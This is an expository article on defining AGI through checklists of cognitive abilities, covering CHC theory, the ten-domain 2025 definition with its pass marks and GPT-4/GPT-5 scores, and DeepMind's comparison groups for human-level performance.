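# Defining AGI by a checklist of cognitive abilities, and choosing the pass marks

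## What a checklist definition of general intelligence consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth of ability that humans have, but there is no agreed test for it. A checklist definition is an attempt to provide one, in which a system counts as AGI when it meets a stated list of measurable criteria. The list usually consists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning or memory, each with a test and a pass mark, and the results are combined into a verdict. A leading example is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which divides general intelligence into ten abilities and scores a system from 0 to 100%.

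When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Two weeks later, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. To test whether a system is "as capable as a human", someone must specify which abilities count, which tests measure them, which humans provide the comparison and how well the system must do. The phrase also fails to distinguish breadth of ability from level of ability. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A checklist specifies breadth through the abilities it lists and level through the pass marks.

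Definitions based on economic output depend on the paid work a system can do or the money it earns, and need no list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their definition from these and do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation.

### Six choices

Whoever writes a checklist has to settle six things:

1. The domains, meaning the broad abilities on the list.
2. The test for each domain.
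3. The pass mark, the score that counts as a pass on a single test.
4. The weight, or how much each domain contributes to the total.
5. The combining rule, the formula that turns domain scores into one score or verdict.
6. The final bar, the combined score at which the whole system counts as AGI.

A hypothetical checklist covers language, reasoning and memory, each tested on a scale from 0 to 100 with a pass mark of 80. Language and reasoning are worth 40 points each, and memory is worth 20. A pass earns all of a domain's points and a fail earns none. A system needs 75 points to count as AGI. A hypothetical system that scores 96 in language, 82 in reasoning and 55 in memory passes the first two tests, so it earns 80 points and counts as AGI. Each further row of the table changes only one of the six choices.

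| Choice changed | New setting | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As described | 80 points | AGI |
| Domains | Hearing replaces language; the system scores 30 on it | 40 points | Not AGI |
| Test | A harder reasoning test, on which the system scores 61 | 40 points | Not AGI |
| Pass mark | 85 on every test | 40 points | Not AGI |
| Weight | One third of the points for each domain | 66.7 points | Not AGI |
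| Combining rule | The lowest of the three scores stands for the whole | 55 | Not AGI |
| Final bar | 85 points | 80 points | Not AGI |

The system is the same in every row. Some of the changes, such as a pass mark of 85 instead of 80, are so small that a news report of the verdict would probably leave them out.

The pass mark and the final bar are easy to confuse because both are often percentages. The pass mark is the score a system needs in a single domain, such as 80, while the final bar is the total it must earn across the whole list, such as 75 points. If the final bar is 100 points, a system that fails any one domain fails overall. As long as no weight is zero, the weights then have no effect on the verdict and only determine how far short a failing system appears to fall. This is true of the weights Hendrycks and colleagues use, because they set their final bar at 100%.

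*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, gives three common rules for combining scores. Each uses R(i), the system's expected score on problem i. The worst-case rule takes the lowest R(i), and the best-case rule takes the highest. The average-case rule takes the sum of p(i) × R(i), where the weights p(i) add up to 1. For the invented system, the three rules give 55, 96 and 0.4 × 96 + 0.4 × 82 + 0.2 × 55 = 82.2.

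A best-case rule is useless for defining generality, since a chess program would pass on chess alone. An average is compensatory, which means that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Here the 96 in language offsets much of the weakness shown by the 55 in memory, which a minimum rule would not allow. A compromise is to keep the average and add a floor, a mark that every domain must reach. The system keeps its 82.2 with a floor of 50 but fails with a floor of 60. The points rule in the table is also compensatory, since two passes outweigh a fail, but less so than the average because marks above 80 earn nothing extra.

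Averaging also requires scores on a common scale. Hernández-Orallo notes that if one problem has scores from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the average. Turning every score into a pass or a fail removes this difficulty, but it discards by how much the system passed or failed.

### Where the domains come from

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, rather than simply choosing the ones that seem important. CHC theory sorts human cognitive abilities into narrow abilities, broad abilities and a general factor. It is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, whose method was factor analysis.

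Factor analysis begins with a table of correlations. Many people sit many tests, and for each pair of tests the researcher computes how far the people who do well on one also do well on the other. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on cognitive tests correlate positively, whichever pair one picks. The analysis then looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that would reproduce the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vocabulary test and a reading test correlate at 0.7, that two number puzzles also correlate at 0.7, and that either language test correlates with either puzzle at 0.4. One factor common to all four tests can account for the 0.4. The additional 0.3 within each pair calls for two more factors, one for language and one for puzzles. In symbols, a person's standardised score on a test is

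a·g + b·F + e

where g is the general factor, F is the factor for that group of tests, e is whatever is peculiar to the single test, and a and b say how strongly the test depends on g and F. In the example, a² = 0.4 and b² = 0.3.

CHC theory arranges these factors on three levels. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* puts about 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. The middle level has 8 to 10 broad abilities, such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The general factor at the top accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test.

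The list of broad abilities is less settled than a round number like ten suggests. Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets, but he combined the results using what the OECD review calls "informed but subjective" judgement. The theory's name also overstates the agreement behind it. According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, while Horn and Carroll still disagreed about the general factor. Horn thought this factor was a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both men and co-authored the 2025 definition, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

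The number of broad abilities in CHC theory varies with the edition. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight, and *Giftedness* reports an updated version with 16. Many people would put attention on any list of mental abilities, but *How do we measure attention?* points out that it is not a separate broad ability in the theory. It appears under reasoning, working memory and speed. In a checklist with equal weights, the way abilities are divided affects how much each one counts. CHC theorists used to treat long-term retrieval as one broad ability and later split it into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise have one domain for storing long-term memories and another for retrieving them, at 10% each. If they had kept a single domain at the same weight as the others, long-term memory would count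 for about half as much.

Critics have also called the theory circular because test makers used it to design the Woodcock-Johnson batteries, a widely used series of intelligence tests, and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew largely accepts this criticism for the early years but considers it moot today. He cites a later analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. This is good evidence against circularity, but it comes from people, so it doesn't show whether the same domains are the right ones for a machine.

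The OECD review started from the same theory as the 2025 definition but reached quite a different list. It would leave out memory, partly because technology reduces the need to memorise arbitrary strings, and it considers tests of hearing and processing speed less relevant to AI. In the 2025 definition, working memory, long-term memory storage, auditory processing and speed together make up 40% of the score. The review was written with future work in mind, and its reason for dropping memory does not seem strong for a machine that should retain what it learns from one day to the next.

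Factor analysis detects only abilities in which people differ. If every healthy adult does something equally well, their scores don't vary, so there are no correlations from which to identify a factor. A checklist based purely on factor analysis could therefore omit an ability that all humans share but a machine lacks.

### Marks relative to people and marks set by content

A pass mark can be based on how other test-takers perform or on mastery of the subject matter. "Better than half of adults" is a relative mark. A driving test uses a mastery mark, because the candidate must drive safely regardless of how other candidates do.

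IQ is a familiar example of a relative scale. Test makers convert raw results so that the adult population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, assuming that scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve. An IQ of 115 is then one standard deviation above the mean and higher than the scores of about 84% of adults, which puts it at the 84th percentile. An IQ of 130 is at about the 98th percentile. Question difficulty is also relative on these tests, because test makers measure it by the share of people who answer correctly.

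Percent correct is different from percentile rank. If 80 out of a hundred adults get at least 46 of 50 easy questions right, somebody with 45 right has answered 90% correctly but is no higher than the 20th percentile. On a hard mathematics paper where nearly everyone gets fewer than ten out of 50 right, a score of 25 could be above the 95th percentile. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the comparison group scored, so nobody can tell how a pass mark of 90% correct compares with human level until humans have taken the test.

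The meaning of a score also depends on which humans it is compared with. A score that beats most adults may be below average among graduates, and "a well-educated adult", the standard in the 2025 definition, is a narrower comparison than "a human". Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who pioneered AGI as a field, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". On a relative scale there is no single human level, because people's scores are spread along the whole scale.

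Pass marks set relative to other people are harder to meet when a checklist requires a pass in every domain. Half of all people beat the median on any one test, but most would fail a checklist that required them to beat it in several domains. If abilities were unrelated, only one person in eight would beat the median in three domains, and one in 1,024 would do so in ten. Real abilities correlate, which raises the share. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of domains, the share is exactly 1/(n + 1) for n domains, so a quarter of people would pass a three-domain checklist and one in eleven would pass a ten-domain one.

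Mastery marks don't have this problem, since in principle everyone can pass. But somebody has to decide what is worth mastering and how much of it is enough. Examination bodies have formal procedures for making this decision, called standard setting.

### From a single test to a list

The oldest well-known proposal used one test. In Alan Turing's imitation game, as usually interpreted, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and must say which is the machine. Hernández-Orallo notes that Turing introduced the game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that others later took it for an actual test. A single test leaves nothing to weight or combine, although the interrogator can raise any subject.

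Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, listed 13 requirements on a mind in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), a paper mainly about the idea that minds belong to a class of physical systems that hold and manipulate symbols. The requirements include flexible behaviour, operation in real time, the use of vast amounts of knowledge, natural language and learning. In 2003 the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere distilled them into 12 criteria, proposed a way of grading each, and called the result the Newell Test. They used it to grade two theories of human cognition, rather than machines. The theories were classical connectionism (a family of neural-network models) and their own, ACT-R. For language, they asked whether a theory was ready to take a test of language proficiency.

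The Newell Test was originally going to use letter grades. Reviewers then persuaded its designers to include a rival theory, and they thought it improper to grade their own theory against it. Instead, they ranked each theory's results only against that theory's other results. Each theory received one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Since every theory ends up with the same set of grades, the grades cannot produce a meaningful total or show whether a theory passes. The Newell Test had domains and something like a test for each, but it set no pass mark.

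Commentators on the Newell Test raised points that also apply to AGI checklists. *Newell's list* (2004) credits the test with being explicit where Turing's test is not, but says it does not contain Turing's test because its account of cognition is incomplete. *Poppering the Newell test* (2003) objects that the Newell Test stresses the areas a theory should cover instead of trying to exclude false predictions. Similarly, a list of things an AI system can do may leave out the things it gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by including the avoidance of hallucinations (made-up facts) in their memory retrieval domain.

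Others proposed borrowing the tests as well as the domains. Early AI researchers already imagined a program that would take a standard intelligence test. Much later, Hernández-Orallo reports, Selmer Bringsjord and a colleague proposed "Psychometric AI", which counts an agent as intelligent if and only if it "excels" at every recognised and validated intelligence test. This rule is as strict as taking the minimum score, but it sets no score for "excels". Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged the makers of Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to let his editorial board give it an IQ test. His challenge had two levels. Programmers could see the types of test in advance at the easier level but not at the harder one, and only a computer that passed the harder level could count as truly intelligent.

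By then a program had already done respectably on many IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96.27 over 12 tests, within the human average range of 92 to 108. They had seen the kinds of question beforehand and programmed for them, and they said plainly that the program was not intelligent. Its individual scores ran from 59 to 112.5, so despite its average it did far worse than a typical person on at least one test.

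Keeping the questions secret would have stopped that program, but Hernández-Orallo has two objections that secrecy does not remove. First, the examiners might pick tests that put machines at a disadvantage and replace them whenever a machine passes, so the pass mark would move with the technology. Second, psychologists have studied how test questions relate to abilities only in humans. For example, reaction time correlates with intelligence in people, but there is little reason to expect the same of machines. The second objection seems harder to answer. A vocabulary test is a fair indicator of a person's verbal ability because people who know many words also tend to understand paragraphs. For machines, that link has to be established separately, by checking whether systems that score high on the test also do well on other tasks that need the same ability.

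## The ten-domain definition of 2025 and its pass marks

The checklist that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 defines AGI as a system with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition requires both breadth (versatility) and depth (proficiency). Ten appendices describe tests worth 100 percentage points in total, and a system must earn all 100 to count as AGI. The checklist's 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the longstanding language-model critic Gary Marcus, and McGrew.

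The authors do not say how old the well-educated adult is, where this person lives or what schooling counts. They mean abilities that such people often have, not their pooled knowledge, which no single person has. In the limitations section, they add that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is not the same as having a college degree.

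The definition covers only mental abilities, so it includes no tests of touch or motor skill. The closest is a test of how quickly a system can move a virtual mouse. The paper also distinguishes AGI from several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Recursive AI" would carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Another kind is an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, so a system could be dangerous well before it reaches 100%.

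*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival AGI definitions, finds that the ten-domain definition leaves out autonomous agency but doesn't state whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. Almost every test in the definition's appendices begins with a request from a tester, so on a literal reading a system could earn nearly all the points without starting a task on its own.

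### Ten domains at ten points each

Each domain is worth 10% of the total. The table shows how the authors divide each domain's ten points and how many they gave to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Abilities and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
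| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind (working out what others believe) 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist of stories and events 3, verbatim recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
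| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, image and video generation 3, visual reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks at 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The definition adds the ten domain scores. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, this is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, with each domain scored from 0 to 100. Below the final pass mark, the score is therefore fully compensatory, and a point for rhythm makes up for a missing point in planning.

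The ten domains are adapted from CHC theory. The speed domain draws on three of the theory's broad abilities (processing speed, reaction and decision speed and, to a lesser extent, psychomotor speed), and general knowledge draws on two. The appendices name the nearest CHC ability for most tests, but not for those of theory of mind, planning, hallucinations and synthetic voice quality, which together are worth ten points.

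*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes CHC theory, which was developed independently, from the later choices of how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. It credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can narrow the list to suit a system after seeing its scores. But the century of factor analysis that supports the theory does not support the later choices, such as whether 80% or 90% on a particular test should earn a point.

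In people, reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more than a tenth of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues don't, because the correlation may not hold for AI systems, and they describe their equal weights as agnosticism about which abilities matter most. Hernández-Orallo objected to borrowed human tests for much the same reason. The objection also applies to the list of domains, which comes from correlations between people's scores, and it is not obvious why these would be reliable enough to choose the domains for a machine but not to weight them.

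Weighting the domains equally gives the skills within them quite unequal weights. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly or telling which of two notes is higher, while avoiding hallucinations is worth four. Fluency, the largest entry in the table at six points, combines six skills worth one point each, such as listing uses for a pencil or finding words that rhyme with "tone". Visual working memory gets four points and working memory for text gets two, because the reading tests already cover some memory for text.

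Many of the small units are all or nothing. For deduction and theory of mind, for example, a system gets either both points or neither. Other units award points in steps. In mathematics, the first point is for rudimentary ability and the second is for proficiency. In algebra, the first covers problems at the level of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and the second covers competition problems. In science, proficiency in one of three subjects earns one point and proficiency in two earns both. Proficiency in the third adds nothing, because the aim is to test for "appreciable knowledge of science", not knowledge of every subject.

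### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Reasoning contributed seven of these, mathematics six, hearing six, vision four, reading and writing four, working memory two and general knowledge one. GPT-4, as tested, could not process images or sound. Vision, hearing, and the visual and cross-sensory parts of working memory account for 12 of the 30 points, so a good part of the rise reflects new kinds of input and output.

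GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored the same in three domains, which were speed, retrieval and long-term memory storage. In speed, both earned three points from reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-4 lacked the sensory abilities that many of the other speed tests require, and GPT-5 was too slow at them. The authors ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and counted time spent "thinking" about a simple task against the time limit. In retrieval, both models were fluent but hallucinated too often to earn any of the four points for accuracy. Both scored zero in long-term memory storage.

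The zero depends on how memory is tested. The tester first gives the system something new to learn, such as a 3,000-word story, the names of several cartoon aliens or an arbitrary cipher. After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the tester asks about it in a new session, with external tools disabled. These conditions prevent the system from simply keeping the material in its context window, the text that a language model can process at one time.

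Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long context windows in place of memory a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They also call using a search engine to avoid hallucinations a contortion, since a search engine cannot store what a particular user said last week. This is a fair reason to test memory separately. However, the memory rules mention only one external tool, internet search. The paper does not settle whether a file of notes that a product saves between conversations is a tool or part of the system, though up to ten points depend on it.

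GPT-5 scored 43 points short of the final pass mark of 100%. It lost ten points on long-term memory storage, seven on speed, six each on working memory, memory retrieval and vision, four on hearing, three on reasoning and one on general knowledge. In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" called a score of 100% unlikely within a year because of these gaps.

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and the current version gives 57%. The paper does not explain the change, and its discussion section still says 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which used the figures from the first version, has the same GPT-5 scores for retrieval, vision, hearing and speed as the current table. So either the combined score for the other six domains fell by a point, or the first total was added up wrong. One point doesn't matter for a system this far below the pass mark, but it would decide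 whether a system that had every other point passed.

A more serious limit is that the paper reports the points but not the test results behind them. Readers can't tell whether GPT-5, which earned no points for visual reasoning, missed the pass marks by two percentage points or fifty.

### Where the pass marks come from

The appendices contain several dozen numerical marks. The next table sorts them by apparent origin and shows which are necessary and which are sufficient. A system must meet a necessary mark to earn the points, while meeting a sufficient mark is enough to earn them, subject to checks. Where the text says only that a score "must" or "should" reach a figure, the table lists the mark as necessary.

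| Apparent origin | Test and ability | Mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured human score | LogiQA 2.0 (deduction) | 86% | Sufficient |
| Measured human score | FANToM (theory of mind) | 87.5% | Necessary |
| Measured human score | ToMBench (theory of mind) | 85.4% | Necessary |
| Measured human score | LibriSpeech (transcribing speech) | Word error rate under 5.83% on clean audio, under 12.69% on harder audio | Necessary |
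| Exam grade | Advanced Placement exams in 12 subjects (knowledge) | 5 out of 5 | Sufficient |
| Exam grade | GRE essay (writing) | 4 out of 6 | Sufficient |
| Percentile | Raven's matrices (induction) | 50th and 90th | Converts directly to points |
| Round number | GSM8K (arithmetic), MATH (geometry) | 95% | Sufficient |
| Round number | MATH (algebra) | 90% | Sufficient |
| Round number | Dual n-back (working memory) | 85% | Sufficient |
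| Round number | ReCoRD (reading), Natural Plan and PlanBench (planning), MindCube Tiny (sense of location), recall of a word list after a delay, ImageNet-R (image recognition) | 90% | Necessary |
| Round number | PIQA (physical common sense), CoQA (reading), ImageNet (image recognition), IntPhys 2 (intuitive physics) | 85% | Necessary |
| Round number | ETHICS (moral common sense), LAMBADA (reading), VSI-Bench (sense of location), five visual reasoning tests | 80% | Necessary |
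| Round number | WinoGrande (reading) | 85% | "Strongly suggests" proficiency |
| Other figure | LongBench v2 (long documents) | 55% | "Suggests" proficiency |
| Other figure | Vectara HHEM (hallucinations when reading documents) | Under 1% | Necessary |
| Other figure | SimpleQA (hallucinations from memory) | Under 5% | Necessary |
| Other figure | Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (grammar) | 60% correlation | Necessary |
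| Other figure | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (adaptation) | Fewer than 15 errors | Sufficient |
| Other figure | Stroop task (naming) | Under 90 milliseconds | Necessary |

Only five marks are labeled "human-level": the three accuracy scores at the top of the table and the two error rates for speech. Their decimals show that someone measured them on a particular group of people.

The exam grades are easier to interpret. Advanced Placement exams are American exams that test secondary-school pupils on college-level knowledge. According to the paper, a 5, the top grade, often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among those who sit the exam. Those pupils chose the subject and studied for the exam, so a 5 in European history is a demanding standard for an adult who left school decades ago. But a system needs to meet the standard in only two of the three science subjects, two of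 the five in social science and two of the four in history, so it can fall short in half of the 12 subjects and still earn all six points.

By far the largest group of pass marks is the 23 round numbers, all 80, 85, 90 or 95%, and the paper gives no derivation for any of them. The measured accuracy scores, at 85 to 88%, fall in the same range, so the round numbers are not wild guesses about what people can do. But the tests differ in difficulty, so the same percentage can be lenient on one and severe on another. For example, the pass mark is 80% on all five visual reasoning tests, which cover mental rotation and folding, reading charts, reading clock faces, judging how to move objects, and a mixture of spatial puzzles. It would be a coincidence if human level were 80% on all of them.

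The 55% mark on LongBench v2 could easily be stricter than the 95% mark on school arithmetic, because LongBench v2 asks questions about very long texts. The 60% mark for grammar is a correlation between the system's judgements of whether sentences are acceptable and the recorded answers. It is not comparable with 60% correct, because guessing would give a correlation of about zero.

The SimpleQA mark uses short factual questions that the system must answer from its own knowledge. It sets no minimum number of correct answers, so a system that declined every question would meet it with a hallucination rate of zero, although a sensible grader would still withhold the points. The mark has unusual weight because all four points for avoiding hallucinations depend on it. A system with a rate of 4.9% can earn all four, while one with a rate of 5.1% earns none.

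The strangest mark is for the Stroop effect, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to test how quickly a system can name things. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and the effect is the extra time they take when the word spells a different colour. This difference does not show how long they took in either case. A system that took ten seconds to name every colour, whatever the word, would have a Stroop effect of zero and meet the mark.

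### Necessary marks, sufficient marks and the grader's judgement

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between solving a dataset and solving the task it samples. They say they usually treat solving the dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. The appendices often depart from this rule, which affects what reaching a pass mark shows.

A system must reach a necessary mark to earn the points, but reaching it does not guarantee them. A system with 88% on FANToM and 86% on ToMBench has met both conditions for theory of mind, but the grader can still refuse the two points if it fails on new examples. When a mark is sufficient, reaching it earns the points, but a system can also earn them in other ways. A system that scores 80% on LogiQA 2.0, below the sufficient mark of 86%, has not failed deduction, because a grader could accept other evidence of the ability. Neither kind is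 a pass mark in the ordinary sense, where reaching the score means a pass and missing it means a fail.

Even a sufficient score is "subject to memorization and robustness checks". *A Definition of AGI* warns that AI companies may train their systems on material very close to the tests, and suggests guarding against this by rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones. It does not say how far a score may drop after rephrasing before the original result stops counting. If a system gets 96% on GSM8K and 91% on a reworded version, the grader has to decide whether it has passed the 95% mark.

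With those checks, sufficient scores can settle 19 of the 100 points, by a count of the appendices. Another 30 have some other figure attached, including the four for induction, where a fixed scale converts percentiles to points. The remaining 51 have no figure at all. Among them are:

- All ten points for speed and five of the six for fluency. The system must match an average or typical well-educated adult, but the authors do not say how fast or how fluent this adult is.
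- Nine of the ten points for long-term memory storage and eight of the ten for working memory.
- Everything in hearing except speech recognition.
- Probability and calculus, where the authors describe the level of the problems but set no score.
- Culture, image and video generation, visual scanning, proofreading longer texts, and handling letters and words.

For these abilities, the paper gives examples and leaves the grader to judge the responses. In one, the system must say that it spilled coffee on its shirt, then repeat the sentence with a sigh in the middle. In another, it hears two chords and must say which sounds more dissonant. For natural conversation, the example is to have a conversation on a topic of interest, and the grader decides whether there were long delays or too many interruptions.

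"A Definition of AGI" deliberately uses a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset. It says that anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Different people may publish different scores, and readers can decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. A list of tasks has an advantage over fixed benchmarks, which become outdated. Companies train on them, and some contain wrong answers, whereas a task description such as "find the typos in this document" has neither problem.

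It also leaves room for graders to disagree, and with a pass mark of 100%, one disputed point can decide whether a system passes. Two graders who both award the other 99 points but differ on whether a synthetic voice sounds robotic will disagree on whether the system is AGI. The paper reports no trial in which independent graders scored the same system, so it doesn't show how large such disagreements usually are.

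### Induction, from percentile to points

Induction is the ability to find the rule behind a set of observations. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a grid of shapes follows an unstated pattern and the solver must supply the missing piece. The authors hold two private sets of these puzzles. Each set exists in a drawn version and in a version that describes the shapes in words, and each version is worth two points. The scoring has four steps:

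1. Take one version, such as the verbal one, and find the system's percentile on each of the two sets, compared with a human population.
2. Average the two percentiles.
3. Give no points for an average below 50, one point from 50 up to 90, and two points for 90 or above.
4. Do the same for the drawn version and add the results.

Suppose a system scores at the 95th and 87th percentiles on the two verbal sets. These average 91, which earns two points. On the drawn sets it scores at the 55th and 41st percentiles, which average 48 and earn nothing, so it has two of the four points. If its weaker drawn result rises to the 45th percentile, the average reaches 50 and the system has three points. The drawn average can then rise to 89 without changing the score.

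GPT-5 earned two of the four points. The published score doesn't show whether it was excellent on the verbal puzzles and below average on the drawn ones, or moderately above average on both.

The upper step, the 90th percentile, also departs from the definition's opening sentence. Since AGI requires every point, a system must do better on these puzzles than most of the people it is supposed to match. The 90th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 119, and the paper refers only to "a human population", so the standard would be higher still if this were a sample of well-educated adults. The 50th percentile would have fitted the phrase "well-educated adult" more closely, and the paper does use an average adult as the standard for speed.

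The calculus test also goes beyond the opening sentence. Its second point requires multivariate calculus, with problems such as finding all the critical points of f(x, y) = x³ − 6xy + y² + 6x + 3y − 5. Many lawyers and historians would not earn that point. The remark about a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension therefore describes the tests more accurately than the main definition does.

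### Visual perception, from one skill to five

The four points for visual perception cover five skills: recognising images, captioning images, spotting what is odd or missing in an image, captioning short video clips, and judging whether a clip is anomalous or physically implausible. A system gets two points if it is proficient at one skill and four if it is proficient at all five. The definition does not specify a score for two, three or four skills, but the natural reading is that these also earn two points.

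A hypothetical system scores 93% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 92% on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. This meets both necessary marks for image recognition. If the grader is also satisfied with how the system handles blurred or partly hidden objects, it earns two points. Its developers then improve it until it can also caption images, notice that a picture of an aeroplane lacks a wing, and describe what happens in a video clip, but these three new skills earn it no more points.

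The last skill, judging videos, requires 85% on IntPhys 2, a test in which the system watches an animated scene and says whether it is physically possible. The system's perception score stays at two if it gets 84%, and rises to four if it gets 86% and the grader agrees. The first and last skills a system acquires are worth two points each, and the three in between add nothing, whatever the order.

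For generating images and videos, the same appendix uses a more even rule, with one point for each of three kinds of output. The rule for visual reasoning is harsher, giving two points to a system that is proficient at every skill tested and none to any other. The authors do not explain why neighbouring abilities follow different rules. GPT-5's two points for perception mean that it had at least one of the five skills and lacked at least one. It could have received its zero for visual reasoning even if it were proficient at everything except reading a clock.

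### What the authors say against their own total

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their list of abilities is not exhaustive, that the knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and that the examples are in English and often concern American culture. They call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and say that other schemes could be reasonable. They also accept that the results depend on these choices.

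Their strongest warning is about the total score. They describe a system with an AGI score of 90% and zero for long-term memory storage. It would have full marks in the other nine domains but forget everything between sessions, which they compare to amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. That comparison is hard to reconcile with adding up the domain scores, and they concede that a simple sum "can obscure critical failures in bottleneck capabilities". They therefore recommend publishing a system's whole cognitive profile along with its AGI score.

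Because the pass mark is 100%, the system with amnesia does not count as AGI, so this problem does not affect the verdict. But a lower total can mislead if it is read as the distance left to AGI. Going from 90% to 100% could mean fixing a few small faults in several domains, or building a kind of memory that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had to any appreciable degree.

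## What the human comparison data can support

To turn "human level" into a number, someone must choose a group of people, test them and pick one figure from the spread of their scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose well-educated adults but don't report testing a sample of them. Two frameworks from Google DeepMind compare systems with different groups of people, and the later one sets out how to collect better data.

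### Three groups of people

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed DeepMind's earlier framework, "Levels of AGI". It ranks systems by performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). It has five levels of performance above Level 0, which covers software without AI.

| Level | Mark | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
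| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson, the quiz program |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

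A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's pass mark on most cognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its competitors at Level 1. They considered these systems Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, was the closest match to most earlier definitions of AGI.

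The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the 50th percentile a much higher mark for some tasks than for others. If 20 out of 100 adults can read music, a system that beats half of them also beats the 80 who can't. The median of skilled adults is then the 90th percentile of all adults. For a skill that nearly everyone has, such as recognising faces, the two percentiles are almost the same.

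The comparison group also changes from task to task. A Competent system has to match the median bookkeeper at bookkeeping and the median French speaker at French, although few people are both. Across many tasks, these requirements form a composite standard that no individual has to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid such a composite.

DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a broader comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability, but they limit the sample to these adults because they also want to know how a system would cope with real situations, many of which require knowledge that people gain in adulthood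 and through schooling. They don't say which country's adults the sample should represent. On a specialist task, this group is easier to beat than Morris's skilled adults, because it includes people who never learned the skill.

| | Levels of AGI | 2025 definition | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Adults who have the skill | Well-educated adults | Adults with at least upper secondary education |
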